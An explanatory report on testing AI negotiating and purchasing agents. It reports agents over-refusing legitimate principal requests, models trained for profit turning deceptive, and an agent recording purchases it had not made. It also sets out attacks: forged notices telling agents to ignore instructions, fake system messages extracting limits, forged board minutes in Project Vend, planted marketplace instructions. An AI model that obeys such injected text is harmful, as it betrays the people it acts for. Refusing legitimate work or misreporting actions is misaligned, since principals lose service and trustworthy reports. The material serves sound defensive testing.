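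Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that dispute bills and cancel subscriptions by phone. The company benefits if customers believe that general-purpose models handle loyalty badly. The code is public, so others can check the results.

Li and Shi tested 13 models. Nine "selective" models failed in 5.5% to 19.5% of cases, averaged across three sets of instructions. They mostly resisted the counterparty's probing and did what the principal asked. GLM-4.6 failed in 46% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The three worst models revealed a secret in only 3% of conversations but refused a legitimate request in 67%, compared with 12% and 14% for the selective group. A company that tested only for leaks would have ranked GPT-5 among the safest choices and missed its refusals of legitimate requests.

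The selective models' leak rate rose to 18% on 24 new items, so their scores on the original items may overstate how well they keep secrets. Selectivity also varied between releases from the same vendor, since Qwen3-32B was selective and Qwen3.5-27B was not.

### What a loyalty prompt can do

Li and Shi studied more than 50 failures and wrote seven rules for the agent's instructions. One rule is to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose credentials and deadlines prove nothing. Another is to decline without naming what the agent is withholding, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is a history. The agent should also keep its public offers strictly better than the private limit, and hold back any conditional permission, such as a one-off $50 discount, until necessary.

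All nine selective models stay at or below 20% with this prompt, according to the abstract, but eight of them were already at 19% or lower without it. Qwen3-32B improved clearly, from 25% to 12%, but Claude Opus got worse, from 11% to 19%, and the group as a whole showed no reliable change. The prompt made the over-refusing models even worse, and GPT-5-mini's failure rate rose from 44% to 76%. It could also make an agent mistake its own principal for a suspicious stranger. In 12 conversations designed to provoke this, the agent refused the principal nine times. When the researchers labelled each message with who the agent was talking to, refusals fell to three.

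Li and Shi then trained small models to imitate a larger model that had the prompt, and tried reinforcement learning and extra training data. None of the versions had both a low leak rate and a low refusal rate, and improving one tended to worsen the other. Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is structural. That is a strong conclusion to draw from training experiments on 8-billion-parameter models, especially as the main improvement was statistically significant under one judge model but not under another.

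They do point to a related trade-off in a commercial product. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, but found that this training contributed to dishonesty. The company dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which became more honest but also "more susceptible to scammers" and worse at negotiating. This trade-off was between toughness and honesty rather than between leaking and refusing, but it means that a newer version of a model can be a weaker negotiator than the one it replaces.

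### When the other side already knows the limit

Bargaining theory predicts that a party who knows the other side's limit will take most of the surplus. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a University of Edinburgh study, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether language models do this. Two copies of the same model haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

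The researchers compared four conditions: both sides knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each side knew only its own. An uninformed agent knew the range containing the other side's limit but not the exact figure. When only one side knew both limits, the uninformed side did better in all five models.

| Model | Surplus taken by an uninformed buyer | Surplus taken by an uninformed seller |
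|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The opening offers explain much of this. Uninformed agents opened near the end of the interval that favored them, and in about two-thirds of trials this was beyond what the other side could accept. They then made concessions but still finished ahead. Informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more, perhaps because knowing that a deal was available made them settle for one. Informed agents also tried to mislead, but this didn't get them a better price. A judge model rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

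It would be risky to conclude that a leaked limit does no harm, because each model played only against itself and a profitable deal was always available. Zhu and colleagues found that leaks hurt buyers in some of their negotiations. Sellers asked early for the buyer's budget, and many buyers revealed it despite instructions not to unless necessary. The sellers then quoted prices close to that budget, sometimes above the list price, and the buyers accepted.

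Training can also teach an agent to use what it knows to get a better price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its own surplus as the reward and no reference to deception. When the trained model played an informed buyer against an untrained seller, the price moved in its favour by about 45% of the available surplus, and its honesty score fell by 0.35 points. Trained sellers' honesty scores fell by up to 0.72 points, and one version of the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by trading. When the model trained as both buyer and seller, it closed fewer deals and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14 percentage points.

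These results come from one small model with its reasoning switched off, and before training, that model did not favour the uninformed side. But a supplier that negotiates thousands of contracts has good reason to train an agent for profit. The next section covers opponents trained this way.

### The price of a disclosed limit

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures how much an agent's limit is worth to a counterparty that fully exploits it. In its test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, agents negotiate refunds, medical bills, rents and private sales with a scripted counterparty. If the agent states its limit, the script offers exactly that amount and refuses to move. Liu deliberately made the script harsher than today's language models, citing the Edinburgh result as evidence that it is. The two studies are compatible. Current models often fail to use what they know, but one line of ordinary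 code is enough to make a counterparty use it, so a principal should plan for the harsher case.

Liu scores surplus from 0, for a deal exactly at the limit, to 1, for the best deal a faithful agent could reach. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit and changed nothing else, the average fell to 0.00. If the limit for the car is $12,000 and the best possible price is $14,000, that is the difference between selling it for $13,400 and selling it for $12,000.

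Liu also inserted the sentence into the first message from each of two small language models. In cases where the model reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and had not already revealed the limit, the score fell by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other, or about $600 on the car. The language models lost less than the rule-based agent because their scores were lower to begin with. With the sentence inserted, both averaged slightly below zero across all the cases.

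The 17 open-weight models that took the full test stated the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one stated the limit more often than they broke it, so an agent that never exceeds its authority may still lose the principal money by revealing the limit. In one case, an agent seeking a credit from an internet provider asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint unless it got at least $145, and the provider offered $145. Overall, 48% of the agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. When the principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

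Liu tested each situation with several tactics. False deadlines and invented rules hardly changed the breach rate, while an instruction planted in the counterparty's message raised it by 16 points. But the script used fixed templates, so a person who adapts the story might have more success with false deadlines than the script did.

Liu's results also bear on the PrincipalBench findings. Li and Shi's prompt cut the share of negotiations in which Qwen3.5-9B reached a deal from 59% to 26%, and the share it handled faithfully fell by seven percentage points. That supports the idea of a trade-off. But Gemma-4-26B-A4B disclosed its limit in only 2% of negotiations and had the highest deal rate of the 17 models, 82%, so a model can keep a secret and still make deals. Qwen3.5-27B behaved very differently in the two tests. It refused nearly everything on PrincipalBench, yet it reached a deal in 74%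 of Liu's negotiations and disclosed its limit in 33%. The tests differ in format, and Liu switched the model's reasoning off. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that was tight-lipped or over-cautious in one benchmark will behave the same way in a new setting.

### How offers reveal a limit that nobody states

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes an agent buying health insurance for Alice, whose secret budget is $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase ($100) is 40% of the first ($250). If each later increase is also 40% of the one before, the remaining increases ($40, $16 and so on) will total about $67. The insurer can therefore estimate that the offers will stop near $3,017, which is within 1% of Alice's budget, even though the agent never mentioned that budget.

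If the counterparty knows the agent's rule, it can do better than an estimate. Rani's basic agent starts at s and moves towards its limit θ over T rounds, so that its offer in round t is

oₜ = s + (θ − s)(t/T)^α

where α sets the pace. Rearranging gives θ = s + (oₜ − s)/(t/T)^α. Suppose the agent starts at $2,400, moves at a steady pace (α = 1) and reaches $2,700 halfway through. The limit must be 2,400 + 300/0.5, or $3,000.

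Rani then tested observers that had to learn the pattern from past negotiations. In simulated data, three kinds of statistical model estimated the limit to within 5% of the range of possible budgets about 82% to 83% of the time. Always guessing the middle of the range worked about 10% of the time. Rani's proposed defence adds a random amount to each offer, large in the early rounds and smaller near the end. It cut the observers' success rate to between 33% and 40%, and adapting to the randomness raised an observer's success rate by less than two percentage points.

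With the defence, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97% to 90%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. The agreed price rose from 89.0% of the agent's limit to 90.8%. Rani counts this as a small gain in surplus, but a buyer with a $3,000 budget would pay about $54 more.

Whether the randomness is worth this cost depends on how many counterparties would try to infer the limit. For a seller who normally gains $1,000 and would lose all of it to a successful inference, the missed deals cost about $66 per negotiation. For every 100 counterparties that try to infer the limit, the randomness stops about 43 that would otherwise have succeeded. The defence therefore saves more than it costs if more than about 15% of counterparties try, ignoring the slower talks and any effect on price.

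These figures are a rough guide, because a formula generated the offers and the observers only watched. A real counterparty can choose its own offers to draw out more information, and one that deals with the same agent repeatedly can average out much of the randomness. Nobody has shown that language models' offers are as easy to read as the formula's, but Zhang and colleagues found that each model keeps a recognisable style of making concessions across different counterparties, which suggests there is a pattern to learn.

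### Project Deal and the users who did not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and real goods. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded on their behalf for a week without asking for approval. Each person had $100 to spend. In the market whose deals the company honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

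Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, in place of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar gap with older models. Buyers with a weak agent paid up to 2% more than in an even match, and sellers with one received up to 14% less. (Stanford HAI describes the 14% as lost profit, but it is the fall in the sale price, so the fall in profit would be larger.)

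The participants didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices those sellers had set. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

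Project Deal's participants were colleagues trading household items, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive, so the experiment did not test agents against an adversary. One agent advertised that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike, and the other agent asked for $75 and came down to $65. Everyone had the same $100 budget, so the agent revealed little, but a seller out for money would have started much closer to $100. The experiment shows how much money people lose by using a weaker model among friendly traders, and they could lose more against someone trying to exploit the model.

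### Running a test on one's own negotiating agent

A principal's satisfaction is weak evidence of a good deal, so a company needs to compare the agreed prices with a known range. It can do this by inventing both sides' limits and scripting the counterparty, as Liu did. The scripted counterparty should offer exactly the agent's limit whenever the agent states it. The company can then run each negotiation twice, once normally and once with the limit added to the agent's first message. The difference in price shows how much secrecy is worth in that kind of deal.

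Software can search for the limit, and for facts such as a deadline, in everything the agent sends, including the emails and advertisements it drafts. It will miss paraphrases such as "a little over twelve", so somebody should also read a sample of the conversations. Some trials should have no range of possible agreement, to test whether the agent walks away when it should. Others should include ordinary requests from the principal, to test whether the agent still does its job.

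The company can test whether the offers themselves reveal the limit by repeating the same negotiation many times at each of two limits, say $12,000 and $12,500, and changing nothing else. If the agent's average opening offer differs between the two, a counterparty could learn something about the limit from the offers. Randomising the offers would make the pattern harder to detect. An agent that never receives the real limit can't reveal it at all, and a later section covers that option.

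## Testing a negotiating agent against opponents that search for weaknesses

A company also needs to test its agent against opponents that learn. A scripted counterparty bargains the same way every time, but a supplier or buyer with money at stake would drop the tactics that fail and repeat the ones that work. Attacking a system to find its weaknesses is called red teaming. Researchers have automated it for negotiation, and people have done it by hand to get free snacks from an AI shopkeeper.

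### How profit-driven red teaming works

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, built an opponent that learns from a single number, the profit it makes. The agent under test, which they call the target, stays fixed throughout. The opponent is always the model GPT-5.2, and its starting prompt contains little more than the rules, its private costs and an instruction to maximise its own payoff. The search then improves that prompt:

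1. It generates three variants of each prompt in the current pool.
2. An opponent using each variant plays several negotiations against the target, and software calculates the average profit.
3. The four most profitable variants form the next pool, and the search discards the rest.
4. After five rounds, the most profitable prompt in the pool wins.

That makes 60 variants at most. The winning prompt and the starting prompt are then each tested in 20 new negotiations against the target. The new negotiations matter because the best score among 60 variants is usually partly due to luck.

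The search keeps any tactic that increases the opponent's gain, including hard bargaining that no security filter would flag. Nobody has to list attacks in advance or label transcripts, and no language model has to judge whether a message was deceptive. But the method only works where software can calculate what each side gained.

### What the search did to six models in the ultimatum game

In one of the four games that Wang and colleagues used, two players have 100 to divide and ten turns between them to agree. Each has a private cost of 30, so a player who accepts a share of u gains u − 30. In any deal, the two gains add up to 100 − 30 − 30 = 40, and an even split gives each player a gain of 20. If they don't agree, both get zero. An opponent that gains more than 40 has persuaded the target to accept a deal that is worse for it than no deal.

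Against MiniMax-M2.5, the optimised opponent earned 57.85 on average. It took 87.85 of the 100 and left the target 12.15, a loss of 17.85 after the target's cost of 30.

| Target | Opponent's surplus before the search | Opponent's surplus after the search | Target's surplus after the search | Target's surplus with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
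| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the opponent searched for weaknesses, it did about equally well against all six models. After the search, GPT-OSS-120B lost ten times as much as Kimi-K2. A company that compared the models only in ordinary bargaining would have had no reason to prefer Kimi-K2.

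In the GPT-5.2 row, the two surpluses after the search add up to 26, although every deal shares out 40. Failed negotiations would explain the gap. If 13 of the 20 games ended in a deal, the average total would be 13 × 40 / 20 = 26. This is inferred from the averages, but it also closely fits the spread of the opponent's results, which is by far the widest of the six. If so, GPT-5.2 refused in about a third of the games and lost about 20 in each of the others, more than MiniMax-M2.5 or GLM-4.6 lost per deal. Judged only by the opponent's profit, GPT-5.2 would have looked like the safest of the six.

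The optimised opponents also earned more against every target in the other three games. In the sale game, the opponent wanted to rent a computer chip that was worth $80 to it and cost the target $40 to provide. If every negotiation ended in a deal, GPT-OSS-120B rented it out for about $20 on average. In a sealed-bid auction for an item worth 30 to each side, the opponent's average surplus against the same model was 29.15, so it was winning with bids of about 1. In the last game, two players could fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each of them. GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole 100 and lost 30.

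Software that rejects any deal below the target's cost would have prevented the losses in the ultimatum game and the sale, but such a limit doesn't get an agent a good price. It would have helped GPT-5.2 less in the sale, where the opponent rarely needed to push it below cost. The opponent's surplus there rose from $17.85 to $36.75 out of a possible $40, which left GPT-5.2 about $3 above its cost.

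### The tactics that the search selected

Wang and colleagues grouped the opponents' messages by similarity and had a language model name the groups. Some messages were standard haggling: extreme opening offers, claims of a rival quote about to expire, and repeated questions about the lowest acceptable price. Others were lies about the procedure. One opponent claimed the display had swapped the two players' shares, so an offer of 5 was really an offer of 95. Another posed as a marketplace compliance office and warned that prices outside an approved band would trigger an audit.

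Wang and colleagues say the opponents relied mainly on negotiation tactics of this kind and not on prompt injection, but their own groups seem inconsistent with that. In each of the four games, at least one group consists of messages disguised as official notices that dictated the target's next move, often with an order to ignore its earlier instructions. Those messages are prompt injection in the sense used so far. A filter might catch them, but it would have no basis for blocking the extreme opening offers or the questions about price.

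In many of the false notices, the opponents also posed as the people running the test and told the target that it would score better by accepting quickly. An agent in a purchasing department has less reason to believe that. Some of the measured losses may therefore depend on the game setting, although a real opponent could presumably pose as the trading platform instead, as one opponent in the test did.

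### What the distilled rules fixed

An agent's failures can also be used to defend it. Wang and colleagues selected the most damaging games, in most cases those where the target did worse than if it had refused. They gave the transcripts to the target model, which summarised its recurring mistakes in a short list of notes. They then added the notes to the top of its prompt and changed nothing else. Against the same opponents, all six models now had a positive average surplus in the ultimatum game. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, went from −25 to 7.

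The improvement is large, but mostly because the models stopped accepting terrible deals. MiniMax-M2.5's 1.55 is barely better than the zero it would have earned by refusing every offer. Before the search, the same models may have earned as much as 18 to 20 against the unoptimised opponent.

These results also come from tests against the tactics that the rules describe. An attacker would look for new tactics once the old ones stopped working. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary retests with newly optimised opponents, in which the improved targets held up in most settings, while a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. They compared the agents with and without rules only against attackers, so the results don't show whether the rules made the agents refuse reasonable offers from honest counterparties.

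### Thirty thousand absurd arguments

A search that starts from ordinary bargaining prompts may miss the strangest tactics. For the Microsoft study *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues sought more variety by giving a language model about 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many unrelated to trade. The model turned each article into roughly 12 negotiating strategies, for a total of about 30,000. One strategy, based on an article about neural networks, was to claim that the buyer's payment software was mathematically unable to go above $3. Others were to cite an invented treaty on coffee prices or to treat the goods as hostages.

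GPT-5 then used the strategies as the buyer in a simplified version of the Magentic Marketplace, which the next section covers. The seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each. The buyer valued them at $8 each and had $30. They had five turns. Huang and colleagues counted a loss whenever the seller ended up worse off than if it had walked away.

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost money in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and the very small Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. When GPT-5 played both sides without any strategies, there were no losses in 1,000 games. If the true loss rate in those games had been 0.5%, the chance of seeing no losses would have been less than 1%, so the strategies seem to have made a difference. A few of the losses may simply reflect how the market was set up. Ten beans at $4 each come to $40, but only $30 was available to pay for them, so any seller that sold its whole stock must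 have lost money.

The 0.5% loss rate may understate the risk from an attacker who can choose a strategy, because it is an average over thousands of strategies, most of which presumably never work on GPT-5. Someone who found one that did could keep using it. GPT-5.2, a later model, apparently lost money in 13 of 20 games against a single opponent that Wang and colleagues' search had picked from at most 60. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that selecting opponents for effectiveness does more damage than merely varying them. The 0.5% figure also leaves out sales at $4.10, which are nearly as bad for the seller as a loss.

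Huang and colleagues suggest that the absurd arguments work because models don't encounter them in training. People choose which attacks to train against, and they think of attacks that would fool people. A model has no learned response to an invented coffee treaty, so it defaults to being helpful and goes along with the premise. In support, the researchers observed that the sellers usually resisted extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, sometimes naming the tactic in their reasoning.

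Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because their opponents beat newer models with those same familiar tactics after tuning them to the target. A fairer test would run an equal number of conventional strategies in the same market and compare the loss rates, whereas the published comparison is with a buyer that had no strategy. Huang and colleagues offer the idea as a hypothesis and have left defences to a later release.

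Newer models have since overtaken all the models tested in both studies. According to their system cards, the newer models resist planted instructions much better, but that doesn't establish how well they bargain, and Claude Opus 4.8 was easier to scam than its predecessor. A buyer would have to run its own search for weaknesses in Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The MIT competition

People can also search for an agent's weaknesses. In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which each entrant wrote one prompt for a negotiating agent. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, report that 278 people from more than 40 countries took part and their 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations. Entrants could practise and revise their prompts before submitting them. In the final round, every agent met every other agent in bargaining over a chair, a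 rental contract and a job offer. The agents scored points for the value they claimed, the joint value they created, the other side's satisfaction, and speed.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the prompts. GPT-4o-mini is an old model that bargained badly in TERMS-Bench, and current models may respond quite differently.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and pressing one's own interests). Warm agents claimed more value overall because they reached deals more often, but in rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their negotiations ran longer, and longer negotiations more often ended without agreement. An agent called The Art of the Deal had instructions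 to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0, which built rapport and then used what it learned to press for better terms, did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

These are correlations. Nobody assigned the traits at random, and people who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

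Tests of a negotiating agent should include friendly opponents. A friendly opponent keeps the agent talking, and agents in TERMS-Bench also conceded too much in response to warm wording. A hostile opponent gives the agent a reason to leave, in which case it loses only the deal.

Inject+Voss, one of the best agents at claiming value, used prompt injection to get its opponents to reveal their positions. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the opponent to list its planned offers from first to last and assuring it that the other side wouldn't see the answer. When the opponent later proposed anything worse than the final offer it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to do that, a question borrowed from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. Its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 12% of all agents, which hurt its overall ranking, but a dishonest counterparty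 in a one-off purchase would have little reason to care about the other side's satisfaction.

Its designer, Taivo Pungas, works for Pactum, a company that sells automated negotiation and benefits if buyers distrust plain language models. His account, *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, is still useful because it covers what failed as well as what worked. He says he could not convince other agents that they had already offered him a good price. Pretending to have lost their offers and asking for a reminder often got him close to their limits. So did slowly worsening his terms while adding silly extras, such as bags of chips, to keep the conversation going. Once an agent had revealed its position, it tended to honour it.

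Pungas also noticed that the competition's software passed every message to the model as a user message, with only a label to identify the sender. The opponent's text therefore arrived in the same form as the text an agent normally obeys. A company that builds an agent this way makes it easier to attack, and may miss the problem if it tests the model through a different interface.

### What people talked a shopkeeper into

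In the longest-running public test of this kind, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop selling real goods in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, built the set-up and restocked the fridge. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to outwit the agent.

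In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, employees mostly succeeded by asking. Anthropic reports that they talked the agent, Claudius, into numerous discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also priced other metal cubes without doing research and sold them below cost. When one employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for help with harmful substances, so its resistance to dangerous requests was little evidence that it would protect its margins.

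For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, ending with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and improved the tools, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic ranks among the most effective changes.

Anthropic also had a second agent, Seymour Cash, manage Claudius, which needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. A test that counted only discounts would have missed most of this leniency. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, by Anthropic's account, shared many of its blind spots.

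Some of the improvement may have come from a change in the customers' behavior. Anthropic notes that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals and moved on to other tricks. One convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the CEO agent, and Claudius then announced that a human employee was the new chief executive. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until somebody told them that US law bans onion futures.

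New attackers soon showed how much the earlier results had depended on the old attackers losing interest. In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, the agent kept to its rules while only a handful of people were talking to it. Then the newsroom opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them used more than 140 messages to persuade the first version that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging, and it set all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and a live fish, gave both away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

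The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent, restored the prices and refused requests for a while. The journalist who had sent the 140 messages then returned with forged company documents, including minutes in which a board suspended the CEO agent's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the news after some discussion, and everything was free again. Both agents had been deceived in the sense used earlier, since a real board could have given that order. Checking with a named person at Andon Labs would have exposed the forgery.

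Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because the conversation history had filled its context window (the text it can take in at once). Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use. Nobody tested either explanation by changing one thing at a time, but the first would help explain why persistence worked so well.

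A later trial went better for the agent, though it was also easier. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. The journalists seem to have concentrated on forbidden goods, which even the first Claudius had refused, so Vendo may have rejected the letter because of what it requested rather than because it spotted the forgery. Vendo's worst failure came from an ordinary workload of dozens of simultaneous requests, when it recorded items as bought that it had not bought, then ordered everything the night before.

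Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune that the machine in Anthropic's office now does so well that he doubts humans could do much better. He sells such systems and gave no figures. His claim is plausible for a shop whose customers have lost interest in cheating it, but it would be more convincing with results from another newsroom's attempt to cheat the machine.

### Running the search against one's own agent

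Testers first have to decide what to count. For the used car with a $12,000 minimum, the score is the price minus $12,000, less the value of anything else the agent gave away, or zero if there was no sale. Refunds, credits, free delivery and unfavourable contract terms all have to be counted, because an agent under pressure may concede whichever of these nobody is measuring. Suspicious wording should not affect the score, since a polite message can cost the seller $800 while one that looks like an attack costs nothing.

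The company then fixes the agent's exact model, instructions and tools, and has a strong model bargain against it. A search like that of Wang and colleagues is enough to start with. The starting prompts should vary widely, with some warm, some aggressive and some built from odd source material, because a search that starts from similar prompts may never move beyond them. The opponent needs to see only its own profit. Testing 60 variants in 20 negotiations each takes 1,200 negotiations.

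The best opponent should then play a new set of games. Twenty games are too few for a final result, because an agent that loses money in 14% of negotiations will get through 20 without a loss about 5% of the time. Along with the overall average, the report should give the share of negotiations that ended in a deal and the average result per deal. Otherwise, a model that alternates between refusing and losing heavily will look moderately safe, as GPT-5.2 did.

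Human testers should also try to manipulate the agent. The automated opponents had five to ten turns, while the journalist at the Wall Street Journal first succeeded after more than 140 messages and used forged documents to succeed again. Testers should be able to come back the next day, pool what they learn, and send attachments if a real counterparty could. Paying them a share of whatever they extract gives them the same incentive as a dishonest supplier. Some sessions should run while the agent is handling dozens of other requests.

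After each fix, whether a new rule, a tool or a different model, the company should run the old opponent again to confirm that the fix works. It should then run a new search from different starting prompts, because the old opponent exploits only the weaknesses that the company has just repaired. If the new opponent earns as much as the old one did, the agent is still as exploitable as before, but through a different weakness. The company can reasonably stop after several searches in a row find nothing, as long as it reports how large those searches were, since a determined attacker may search for longer.

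The repaired agent should also bargain with ordinary counterparties that make reasonable offers, under the same conditions as before the fixes. Suppose the fixes save $500 on each attack but lose one in ten honest sales, each worth $1,000 to the seller. They then cost the seller an average of $100 per honest customer, and save money overall only if more than one counterparty in six is an attacker.

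## Procurement: choosing suppliers, agreeing terms and paying

A negotiating agent is usually given a counterparty, but a purchasing agent first has to find one. Suppose a company asks an agent to buy 200 office chairs with a fire-safety certificate for no more than $60,000. The agent searches for suppliers, shortlists some, compares their offers, agrees terms and pays. A dishonest supplier controls some of what the agent reads at every stage. Good work at a later stage can't always make up for an early mistake, because an agent that negotiates 10% off the price still loses the money if the supplier has no chairs.

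### Search: listings, credentials and reviews

Suppliers write their own listings, so a dishonest one can claim certificates it doesn't hold, invent reviews, disparage its rivals or plant instructions for any agent that reads the page. It can also list itself under several names to take up more of the search results.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran the main experiment on this stage, a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 buying agents deal with 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or home contractors, which also have agents. Each buying agent looks for one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. It can search, exchange messages, receive priced proposals and pay. The customer's gain from a purchase is

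U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the whole request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items.

The same formula shows why credentials matter so much for the chairs. Suppose certified chairs are worth $80,000 to the company and uncertified ones are worth nothing, because it can't legally use them. Buying from a supplier with a genuine certificate for $60,000 leaves the company $20,000 better off. A rival charging $50,000 is the better choice only if the chance that its certificate is genuine exceeds 87.5%, since 0.875 × 80,000 − 50,000 = 20,000. An agent that compares prices but doesn't verify certificates will often choose the wrong supplier.

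Bansal and colleagues count six manipulation strategies, but one is an honest description used as the baseline. The other five are fake awards and certificates, invented reviews and popularity claims, scare stories about competitors, a planted instruction to choose this business, and a stronger planted instruction disguised as an emergency warning about the competitors. According to the *Magentic Marketplace* summary on Microsoft's website, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent every payment to the manipulating business when it planted instructions. Fake credentials and reviews also drew extra payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

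The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all of them except the strong planted instruction, which made honest restaurants lose some business. The paper also classes GPT-4.1 as resistant, although a chart caption in Microsoft's summary describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini. Qwen3-14B paid manipulators very little, but only because it rarely completed payments to any seller.

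Newer models have replaced all of these and resist planted instructions much better. Their resistance to false credentials is harder to judge, even from a good score on this test, because the test's awards and certificates were all fake. An agent that ignored every credential would have scored as well as one that could tell real from fake. The company buying chairs needs an agent that can tell the difference, but careful reading can't reveal whether a well-made certificate is genuine. A person or some software has to check it with the body that supposedly issued it.

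### Shortlist: why more suppliers can mean a worse purchase

Showing agents more businesses made their purchases worse in the simulated market. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but Microsoft reports that its customers' total gains still fell, from about 1,700 to 1,350.

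Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists of results lead agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, which fills the model's context window and makes the agent more likely to receive a poor proposal early and accept it. This is a hypothesis, and better handling of long contexts may have weakened the effect since. If the effect persists, a dishonest supplier could exploit it without lying about the goods, by flooding the results with near-duplicate listings.

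When the agents started with the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. A company can create similar conditions by having the agent choose from a short list of suppliers that staff have vetted. But the agent then can't choose a good new supplier until somebody adds it to the list.

### Comparison: the advantage of the first offer

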